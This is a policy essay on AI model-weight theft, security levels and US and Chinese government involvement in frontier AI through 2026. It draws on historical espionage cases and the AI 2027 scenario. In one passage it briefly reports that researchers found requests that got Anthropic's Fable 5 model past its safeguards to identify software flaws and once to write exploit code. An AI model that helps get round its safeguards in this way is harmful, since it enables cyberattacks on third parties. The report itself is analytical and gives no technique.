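Chinese companies probably couldn't keep up their pace after a theft, because some of their speed comes from being behind. A company that is seven months behind can see which ideas worked for its rivals and train on their models' answers. At two months behind, it has much less to copy. Suppose China's pace rises linearly with the gap, from half the American pace at two months behind to the full American pace at seven. If a theft cut the gap from seven months to two, the gap would then grow back towards seven without reaching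 it. Half the gain would be gone after about seven months, and after ten months the gap would be a little over five months. The linear relationship is a guess, but if following is easier than leading, the benefit of a single theft should fade.

Repeated theft would avoid this problem. If China advances at half the American pace and steals the newest model every four months, the gap grows from two months to four and then drops back to two. The gap averages three months, less than half of what it was before. But each theft may expose the spy. Dean reports a small poll, taken for the AI 2027 scenario, which put the chance that the US government would discover such a theft within a month at 47 percent. If every theft carried that risk independently, the chance of three thefts each going unnoticed for a month would be 15 percent.

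A model that can automate AI research would be the most valuable to steal, because it would also speed up the thief's own research. Suppose the leader's new model makes its research ten times faster. A rival without the model falls behind by nine months of progress every month, measured at the old speed. If the rival steals the model but has only enough chips for a fivefold speed-up, it falls behind by five. The theft helps the rival a great deal, but the leader still rebuilds its advantage much faster than before. A gap of two months takes one month to grow back to seven, rather than ten months.

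So in an intelligence explosion, one theft could save a rival from falling hopelessly behind without keeping it level with the leader for long. To stay close, it would need nearly as much compute as the leader, or a way to steal each new model within weeks.

### What earlier thefts achieved

In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on the American bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. By that estimate, the theft shortened the American lead from five or six years to about four, a cut of between a fifth and a third. The plans could do little to speed up the slowest parts of the work, which were finding enough uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium.

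Somebody who steals model weights gets far more than Fuchs handed over, since the weights are the finished product and copying them requires no uranium. In that respect AI theft should save more time. But AI models become outdated faster than bombs. A bomb designed in 1945 could still destroy a city in 1949, whereas a four-year-old AI model is of little use against a new one. A rival with good scientists of its own can still build on what it steals. The Soviet Union kept up after Fuchs's arrest in 1950, testing a two-stage hydrogen bomb three years after the Americans did.

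In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing weapons technology has become less useful as weapons have become more complex. Before the First World War, Germany took only about three years to answer Britain's revolutionary battleship HMS Dreadnought with ships of the same type. China's stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service 12 years after the American F-22, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a lot of data about American aircraft. Early J-20s also relied on Russian engines. Gilli and Gilli attribute China's difficulty to the knowledge a modern fighter requires, much of which is unwritten and comes from the experience of thousands of engineers who have already built similar aircraft.

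Their argument applies poorly to a stolen model, which works as well for the thief as for the company that trained it. Stealing one is like stealing a fighter along with a machine that makes free copies of it. The argument applies better to the ability to train the next model, which also depends on experience that a company may never have written down. But China has much more experience building leading AI models than it had building stealth fighters. Its weak point is the most advanced chips, which it struggles to make, as it once struggled to make jet engines.

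East Germany offers the best statistical evidence. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) uses records of the information that East German informants supplied between 1970 and 1989. It matches this information to industries and compares each industry's productivity with that of its West German counterpart. The gap narrowed more in industries for which informants had supplied more information. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the average gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger by the end of the Cold War.

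Twenty years of spying on this scale therefore helped East Germany, but the country remained far behind West Germany. Its economy was poorly run and often couldn't use what the spies learned, so its failure to catch up is weak evidence about China. More worrying for American companies, the study also found that a few very valuable pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and that industries already close to the West German level benefited most. Chinese AI companies are much closer to the American ones than most of East German industry was to West Germany's.

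### The theft in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, Agent-2. The US government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain improve its security, which reaches the top level at the end of the year.

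Dean gives figures for how much AI speeds up research at each company, where 1 would mean no effect.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 2 | 5 | 25 | 1,000 |
| DeepCent | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 200 |
| OpenBrain's speed-up divided by DeepCent's | 1.3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 |

The theft takes place between the first two columns. It narrows the gap between the companies slightly, but OpenBrain's lead then grows faster than ever. So even in the best-known story of a stolen model, the theft doesn't erase the American advantage.

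Sabotage is part of the reason. Dean assumes that by December 2027 American cyberattacks slow the Chinese project by 40 percent. Without these attacks, the project's speed-up would be about 333, and OpenBrain would still be three times as fast. A difference in compute could explain this threefold lead. Given Wang's sevenfold American advantage in compute, American research would be seven times as fast if speed rose in proportion to compute, and 2.6 times as fast if it rose only with the square root of compute.

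Dean based several assumptions on polls at two workshops on AI security. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 21 of 27 people agreed that a state would most likely steal a frontier model's weights from an American company before 2030, and only two disagreed. Seventeen thought that no company would reach SL5 without both government help and legal requirements or strong incentives. Fifteen doubted that a company could reach SL5 within six months, even with a government budget of more than $100 billion.

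The second poll, in January 2025, had about ten participants. They estimated a 51 percent chance that at least one of 200 carefully chosen researchers on an American government project would be a foreign spy or a coerced person, and a 32 percent chance for a Chinese government project.

The polls show that security professionals took the danger seriously, but the groups were tiny, and people who think weight theft is unlikely have less reason to attend a workshop about it. The scenario also includes two events that the participants thought slightly less likely than not. In it, the US government discovers the theft within a month, which they gave a 47 percent chance, and the leading American project reaches SL5 around the end of 2027, when they gave a data centre of the largest size a 42 percent chance of doing so before 2028. Dean says he adjusted both numbers upwards to fit the rest of the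 story. The theft in AI 2027 should be read as an illustration of one possible path, not as evidence that a theft will happen.

Some of the scenario's assumptions have held up well. Dean expected China to remain about six months behind through 2026 and the leading American companies to reach SL3 by the end of the year, and outside estimates are close to both. He also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around the middle of 2026, but there is no public sign of that. In October, Moonshot was still launching its own models and planning to give away the weights of its latest, according to Franzen. If Chinese chips stay divided among competing companies, a stolen model will help China less than it does in the scenario.

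In November 2025, before the rapid progress of 2026, Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027 and that his own estimate was now around 2030. A later date would give both the companies more time to prepare and spies more time to get in.

### What racing gains if theft can't be stopped

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the threat of theft is a reason not to race. A decisive advantage probably requires a large lead, and nobody is likely to get that far ahead if competitors can always catch up by stealing the weights. The leader would pay for the research and bear the risks of hurrying, while its rival would receive much of the result.

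Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the condition that the thief must be skilled enough to use and improve the stolen model. The arithmetic above shows how much depends on what the thief can do. A rival that can steal only once and then advances at half speed does little to threaten a large lead, but one that can steal every new model is a serious threat. They also accept that AI might help companies secure their systems, so they don't consider the argument conclusive.

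Aschenbrenner would reply that the race would continue after a theft, with a smaller gap between the two countries. With a stolen model that could automate AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and the United States would lose the time it had hoped to spend on safety. He thinks the Chinese government might skip safety precautions altogether, and that the United States would feel forced to hurry too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead takes fewer precautions, which supports part of his argument.

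This is a good argument for security, but it does little to justify faster research. Suppose China has a permanent source inside the leading American company and always gets each model two months later. If the United States doubles its pace, China's pace doubles too. The lead is still two months, and both countries have half as long to study each model before the next one arrives. Anyone who believes theft can't be stopped should therefore want the next billion dollars spent on trying to stop or delay it before more is spent on faster research.

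The claims that theft can't be stopped and that the leader will gain a decisive advantage can both be true if they refer to different times. Perhaps a state could steal today's models, but companies will be able to prevent theft before anyone builds a model that would make a state dominant. The timing would be tight, since automated AI research could arrive before SL5 security. Racing makes it tighter because it speeds up the development of dangerous models but not the work on buildings, chips and staff checks that security requires.

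A difference in compute could also reconcile them. A theft gives both countries the same model, but the one with seven times the compute can still run seven times as many copies. If that were enough for a decisive advantage, the United States could get one without keeping any secrets. It would then have less reason to fear China stealing the weights, because China, with fewer chips, could not use them to dominate the United States, though it could still use them to do great harm.

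## Forms of government involvement, from advice to ownership

A government may get involved with a frontier AI company because it fears foreign spies, worries about what customers do with a model, wants the model for its own armed forces, or distrusts the people who run the company. Only some of the powers it could seek would make the model weights harder to steal. The table lists the main forms of involvement, starting with those that give the state the least control.

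| Form | What the state does | What it can then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat intelligence | Tells companies who is attacking them and how | Nothing, since companies can ignore the warning |
| Vetting staff | Investigates people who handle secrets | Who gets access, if the company relies on the results |
| Paying for security | Funds secure buildings, chips or research | Which protections the money buys |
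| Binding security rules | Sets requirements and punishes companies that miss them | How well a company must guard its models |
| Access before release | Tests models before customers get them | Nothing directly, but it learns what the models can do |
| Control of release and export | Permits or forbids a release | Who may use a model, and when |
| Direction | Gives orders to a privately owned company | What the company builds, or for whom |
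| Ownership | Holds the company or the project | Almost everything, including who runs it |

The order is approximate, because a company that depends on government money may have less freedom than one that only has to follow a published rule. Intelligence, vetting, money and security rules can all make theft harder. Early access and control of release mostly address misuse by customers, who never get the weights.

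### Control without a change of owner

In 2024 the researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke predicted that the US government would take control of frontier AI one policy at a time, while private shareholders kept ownership of the companies. They called this "soft nationalization", as opposed to total nationalization, in which the state also takes ownership. They sorted the possible policies into 13 sets, each ranging from mild to severe. To oversee a company, for example, the government might first ask for data, then send inspectors, and finally station officials there permanently. Cheng and Katzke did not recommend any of these policies.

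They expected the government to take over a company outright only as a last resort. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead in AI. Companies such as Google and Microsoft, each worth more than a trillion dollars, have built their plans around frontier AI and would strongly resist a takeover. If a few more limited measures can satisfy the government's security concerns, it has little reason to attempt one.

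The forecast has held up fairly well. By December 2026 the government had arranged early access to new models, forced one company to withdraw two of them, and blacklisted that company as a military supplier, without buying the company. But government control has not grown steadily. The government took its most drastic measure in June 2026 and ended it 18 days later.

Soft nationalization is also a very broad idea. One lever Cheng and Katzke cite is the approval that American drug companies need for new medicines, and few people would call those companies nationalized. The idea is most useful as a reminder that a state can control a company without owning it, but it gives no way to tell whether that control makes secrets safer.

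### Warnings, background checks and money

Intelligence agencies sometimes learn that a foreign service is targeting a company before the company does. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that mainly directed national security agencies to adopt AI faster, but also to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. The partnerships were to include threat intelligence, practice attacks on the companies' defences, help with vetting staff, and better physical and digital security for data centres.

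NSPM-11 is the closest thing to a plan against theft among the federal measures of 2026. Its main weakness is that a company with poor security can decline to take part.

People in the field disagree about whether new channels for sharing information are needed. Meserole told Congress that many frontier developers already have voluntary channels to the government, besides the one they share through his Frontier Model Forum. He thinks building on these would be faster than starting new institutions. *AI Security Priorities*, by Gekker and colleagues, argues that existing channels were not designed for AI incidents, so companies often learn of a failure elsewhere only when it happens to them. Companies can also share very little through the channels they have. Meserole wants clearer guidance on what competitors may share under antitrust and export law, and on when the public could obtain what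 a company tells an agency. Without that guidance, cautious lawyers will probably tell companies to say less.

Some warnings are classified, and only people with security clearances can receive them, which is one reason to involve the government in vetting. An ordinary employer checks criminal records and previous jobs, while a clearance investigation also looks at debts, foreign contacts and travel, which could reveal that someone is open to bribery or blackmail. North Korean operatives have obtained remote jobs at American technology companies with stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs or running a shorter investigation that doesn't lead to a formal clearance.

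The shorter version would suit frontier companies better, since many of their researchers are foreign and security clearances are slow. Either version would give officials some influence over who can work on the best models, and a company in a dispute with the government might reasonably worry about how officials would use that influence.

A theft harms many people besides the company, so the company may have too little reason to pay for security. Government money could fix this problem, which vetting can't. In the earlier example, a measure costs $500 million but saves the company only $200 million on average. The public could pay the other $300 million and save $2 billion. The government could pay directly, give a tax break, or promise contracts to companies that reach a certain security level. It could also let companies use the secure sites of the Department of Energy, which already guards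 nuclear material.

According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes high-security AI computing facilities, but the plan concerns the government's own access to computing power. Even generous funding would take time to have an effect. Gekker and colleagues expect SL5 to take at least five years, which is longer than the SL5 Task Force hopes.

### How experts ranked the options

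*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to rank what governments and companies could do. It drew on "more than 20" leaders and experts. Early interviews with five of them helped produce a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people, half from industry, then added ideas at a workshop and rated the projects for importance. Seven more estimated how much effort each project would take.

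The workshop participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. A 5 therefore counts ten times as much as a 4. If nine people out of ten give a project a 3 and one gives it a 5, the project averages 10.9, which is higher than the average of 10 for a project that all ten people gave a 4.

A separate ranking estimates where additional work would achieve the most:

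cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

All else being equal, a project that nobody is working on scores ten times as high as one that already has nine teams.

| Project | Average importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence for AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
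| Joint public and private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
| Government background checks | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Public collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The deterrence strategy, which would commit the government to responses such as sanctions if another state stole model weights, ranked first for importance, but one person's rating could have changed that. Participants could skip questions, and an average of 46.89 is possible only if nine people rated the strategy and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, its average would have been 36.9 and it would have ranked seventh. It is safest to conclude only that these experts considered both deterrence and intelligence sharing very important, without ranking one above the other.

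The two rankings also measure different things. A public collection of guidance would cost little and help many small organisations, but it would barely hinder a foreign intelligence agency. Confidential computing could hinder such an agency a great deal, but it scores badly on cost-effectiveness because it takes a lot of effort and many people are already working on it.

Four of the projects in the table need a government: the deterrence strategy, the intelligence, the background checks and the joint investment. Companies can develop much of the technology on the list themselves, including confidential computing and sealed hardware for weights. Gekker and colleagues argue that companies cannot reach SL5 without a government, because only a government can provide counterintelligence and specially protected sites. That supports a large public role in security, but none of their 18 final priorities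 is for the government to own or run a frontier company.

Several of the people behind the ranking could profit from it. Gekker and two co-authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits the security of frontier companies, and those two co-authors own part of it. The paper recommends more testing and auditing, and Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author helped found a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, which the paper also recommends. The paper discloses all this, and RAND had reviewers without a financial interest check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The high rankings of red-teaming and audits warrant the most caution. Irregular has less obvious reason to favour a deterrence strategy, which it can't sell.

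### Security rules in California and Europe

By the end of 2026, California and the European Union both regulated how companies protect their AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and their own staff. A company that doesn't follow its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

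SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A company that promised and delivered SL2 would probably comply, even though a foreign intelligence agency could easily get past it. The law may still help a little, because once a company has described its security publicly, employees can point out where it has broken its promises, and the law protects some of them from retaliation.

The EU requires more. Under its AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must give the models and the equipment they run on an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection". The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. A company that signs it must name the attackers its security should stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. From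 August 2026, the European Commission can fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more.

RAND's SL3 should stop roughly this kind of attacker. Outside estimates already put the leading companies at about SL2 or SL3, so the code may do more to keep a careless company from falling behind than to move the best ones towards SL5. Regulators could still use the code to demand more, because a company training a model that intelligence agencies want would find it hard to argue that it didn't expect spies.

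A government can impose these security rules without having any say over what a company builds or when it releases it. In 2026, the US government did almost the opposite, leaving security up to the companies but intervening in their releases.

### Early access to new models

On 2 June 2026, three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose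 these partners together.

The government's standards agency, NIST, had already agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. The order brought in the intelligence agencies and gave them a role in deciding who gets early access. It also stated that this part did not authorise a mandatory licensing system.

The order makes it American policy to protect intellectual property from theft, but it doesn't require companies to take any security measures. The classified test measures how dangerous a model is, not how well its developer guards it. The test also comes too late to prevent theft, because a spy can take the weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before the government's 30 days begin. Officials could still use the results to decide which companies need help most urgently.

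*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, warns that early access could also attract attackers to federal systems, where sensitive details about models and cyber threats would accumulate. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection against insiders. Officials can also avoid taking a copy of a model by testing it through a connection to the company's servers. The briefing adds that the framework could miss dangerous models if a major developer stayed out or if 30 days proved too short.

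### Export controls on two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable went to general customers with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and another model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order gave no specific reasons, but Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, not about theft.

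Researchers at Amazon had found that certain requests would get Fable to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could write the same code. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day.

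The government hasn't published the order, so most of this comes from Anthropic, the company it targeted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the Commerce Department probably used a 2018 law that lets it privately inform a company that certain exports need a licence. The department often sends such notices about sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world.

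Nobody could copy the models by distilling them while they were unavailable, so the order briefly gave Anthropic some protection. RAND recommends reducing the number of insiders with access to a model, and a ban on foreign employees could also do that, but nationality is a crude test of loyalty and the company would lose the work of many good researchers. Neither benefit lasted beyond June, and a hacker who had got into Anthropic's network on 11 June could have stayed there throughout.

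Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick referred to the "diversion risks" the models now presented when he withdrew the controls. In export law, diversion means that something reaches a user who shouldn't have it, which would include theft. But the main change Anthropic described was the new filter, which doesn't protect the weights. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models, faster warnings about failed safeguards, staff and compute for joint research, and work on a voluntary security standard for the industry. The research and the standard might eventually make theft harder, but the company didn't commit to any particular protection for its weights.

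### Whether this amounts to licensing

A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act. For 18 days, the government required a license to export Fable and Mythos. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that "a license is no longer required".

It is disputed whether other companies now need permission too. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of partners would get it at first. Twelve days later Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that OpenAI's consent was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a liberal think tank and a strong critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the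 right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already described the system in June as involuntary licensing in practice.

They are probably right about the leading companies, because a company that expects to lose access to its foreign customers if it refuses a request will treat the request as an order. It is harder to know how far the system extends, because the government reportedly completed its framework in early August and kept it secret. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September to obtain information about the framework. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in a Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that the public still didn't know which models it covered. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent sources.

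Keeping the hacking test secret may be sensible, since publishing it would show attackers what to look for. There is less reason to hide the rules for approving a release. If those rules are secret, nobody can check whether an administration is delaying one company's model for security reasons or to help a competitor it prefers. In an article for the Center, Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and asks Congress to provide that power along with disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

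### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with another part of the government, the Pentagon. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and in February 2026 the Pentagon declared it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that could endanger the systems they contribute to.

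Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation made under a 2018 law on government purchasing (Hickey, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, 2026). Later that month a judge in San Francisco blocked the wider government ban on Claude. On 8 April the Washington court declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). For the time being, Anthropic could sell to other agencies but not to the Pentagon, and military contractors could use Claude only for work outside their Pentagon contracts (MeriTalk).

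In August the California court ruled that one of the Pentagon's designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A Pentagon official said on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

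The designation did nothing to stop foreign spies. The court accepted that there was a risk that Anthropic itself might interfere with a model the armed forces relied on. A military has good reason to worry about this, but the remedy is to buy from another supplier or control its own copy of the model, and neither makes the weights on Anthropic's servers safer from spies.

It might even make theft easier if companies became reluctant to show officials their weaknesses. The kind of partnership NSPM-11 describes requires a company to let the government attack its defences and investigate its staff. There is no clear sign that the dispute has ended such cooperation. Anthropic said at the end of June that it had worked closely with several departments for ten weeks, all after the Pentagon designated it. But other companies have now seen how much a disagreement with one department can harm a company.

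### Direction and ownership

The Pentagon's campaign came close to direction, in which the state tells a privately owned company what to do. A customer is free to reject a supplier's terms, but ordering every agency to drop the supplier also pressures the company to change those terms for everyone. The campaign fell short of direction because Anthropic kept its two restrictions and went on building the models it wanted.

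During the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while private investors kept their shares. No government is publicly known to run a frontier AI company this way. The priority rating that the USCC proposed in 2024 would be a much milder form of direction, requiring suppliers to fill certain AI orders first.

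Direction would let a state impose strict security quickly. Officials could order a company to move its weights to an isolated network, even if this delayed new models for customers. They could also order the company to hurry, and a state that believes it is in a race might well do that.

Ownership usually brings control, but not in proportion to the size of the stake. In August 2025 the US government took about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel without getting a seat on its board. In China, a state-backed fund owns 1 percent of an important subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and has a seat on the subsidiary's board. Neither investment makes anything harder to steal, because a government owner would still have to vet the staff, isolate the network and inspect the suppliers, as a private company would.

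### What China has done

China has focused more on stopping people and companies from taking technology abroad. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly out of concern that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In April 2026 Chinese regulators stopped Meta from buying the AI start-up Manus for $2 billion.

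*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, July 2026) describes a Reuters report that Chinese officials were considering harsher measures. According to unnamed sources, officials had discussed using national security law to charge people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology, and had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to the country's best models. These measures were still under discussion.

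Travel limits protect algorithmic insights better than they protect model weights, because researchers carry insights in their heads and a foreign intelligence service would find it easier to approach them abroad. The limits don't stop hackers, and they may encourage talented people to leave before they become important enough for the state to prevent them from going. The threat of a national security charge could deter an employee who was thinking of selling secrets, but would do little to deter a foreign officer working from another country.

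Punishing leaks also fits awkwardly with Chinese companies' practice of publishing the weights of many of their best models for anyone to download. A law against theft could protect only what the companies keep back, such as training data, methods and unreleased models. If Beijing declared the weights a state secret, it would have to stop companies from publishing them. As of October it had not stopped Moonshot, which was planning to publish the weights of its newest model.

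## Whether weak security justifies a state-run project

A company that can't keep its model weights from a foreign intelligence agency needs help, but that doesn't mean the government should run the company. Aschenbrenner gets from one to the other in a few sentences. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that protecting AGI from the full force of Chinese espionage would take "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community". He then says that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. Cooperation is much less than a project, so the argument needs four more premises:

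1. Only a government has the powers and know-how to stop a hostile state.
2. AI research is safer in a single project than in several companies.
3. Lighter measures, such as security rules and help with vetting staff, would fail or come too late.
4. The extra security is worth the other effects of a state-run project.

### What Aschenbrenner predicted

Aschenbrenner expected the United States to have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, officials become frightened around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after discovering Chinese spies inside the companies. Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power, the leading companies "voluntarily" merge, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure location. He expected an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence to arrive by 2030.

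He doesn't think this has to be literal nationalisation. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggests a joint venture between the AI companies, the big cloud providers and the government. Once the danger had passed, companies could sell civilian versions, as Boeing did with airliners after building bombers. He admits that the joint venture would give private companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction. American companies help make parts of nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a complete one.

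Most of these dates are still in the future. As of December 2026, the companies are competing with one another, and Congress has not funded a project to build AGI. The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research in 278 projects by using AI, rather than to build AGI. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it by July. Aschenbrenner was right that Washington would be much more involved by now, but its biggest interventions of 2026 were about misuse and military contracts rather than spies.

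He also gives reasons for a project that would apply even if the companies' security were perfect. He doesn't want a chief executive to command the most powerful weapon in the world, and he thinks an intelligence explosion would require wartime decisions that a start-up can't make.

### Gladstone's design

The most detailed plan for a national project is in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Harris and Harris of Gladstone AI. After talking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, they concluded that the Energy Department would probably have to oversee the project, because it has experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But most of the energy, defence and national security specialists they consulted, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running it day to day. Their plan therefore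 has companies build the AI while the government supervises and closely monitors security, whether people can control the AI, and who gives the orders.

The government couldn't easily pay for the whole project. The largest cloud companies were expecting to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost 20 percent of the federal government's discretionary spending, and Harris and Harris think a secure project would cost significantly more than that each year. They propose that investors keep paying for research and receive the profits from any models the project can safely sell, while the government pays for security, control and oversight. This division is sensible because investors have too little reason to pay for these themselves.

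The project would build new data centres far from cities and vet staff about as strictly as for a security clearance, but faster. It would also have a counterintelligence team to disrupt foreign AI projects, because the intelligence and special-forces veterans whom Harris and Harris interviewed didn't believe defence alone could work. Accepting this design therefore means accepting covert operations against China as well as stronger security.

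### What only a government can do

The first premise is mostly true of the powers that governments have and companies lack. A company can't legally run operations against a foreign intelligence service or threaten another state with retaliation, and it can't investigate an employee's foreign contacts as thoroughly as a government can. But a government can use these powers to protect a company it doesn't own, as it does for the companies that build its weapons.

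That arrangement has a mixed record. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers who stole data on military aircraft from Boeing and other American contractors. His case counts equally against relying on government help and against the joint venture Aschenbrenner proposes, which he models on Boeing's relationship with the Pentagon.

Governments also lose their own secrets. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management announced that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, and American officials suspected China. The records included relatives, debts and foreign contacts, which a government would also collect to vet AI researchers. A poorly secured vetting programme could therefore help a spy decide whom to approach. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had belonged to the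 NSA, one of the country's most secretive agencies. The following year North Korean hackers used one of the tools in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

These cases don't show that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because the public hears about failures more often than successes, and a personnel office is an easier target than a nuclear weapons laboratory. A government project would probably guard model weights better than a company could alone. But the project should be compared with a company that has the government's help. Suppose the chance of theft is 60 percent for a company alone, 40 percent for a company with help and 35 percent for a government project. Help then lowers the risk by 20 points, and a takeover lowers it by only five more. Nobody knows the real figures, but comparing a government project only with a company that has no help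 makes a takeover look much more useful than it is.

The companies have most of the know-how about AI, which is why neither Aschenbrenner nor Gladstone wants to replace their researchers with civil servants.

### One target or several

If several companies have similar models, a foreign state needs to steal from only one of them and can choose the easiest target. Suppose there are three companies, and a serious attempt on any of them has a 20 percent chance of success. A state that makes one attempt on each has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one model. If the companies merge and the state makes only one attempt, its chance falls to 20 percent. But if it makes all three attempts on the merged project, its chance is again 49 percent. Merging then helps only if the project is better defended than the companies were.

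A single state-run project would probably be more secure than separate companies. According to Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), it would have more money for security than any one company and closer access to the government's best protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones, leaving less time to prepare. Merging the companies would reduce the number of security systems that can fail, but a very large project might have more people and buildings to secure than the separate companies did.

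Forethought concludes that it is unclear whether a merger would make theft less likely overall. It thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than China, which has great resources and would have the strongest reason to try harder. This matters because supporters of a state-run project are mainly worried about China.

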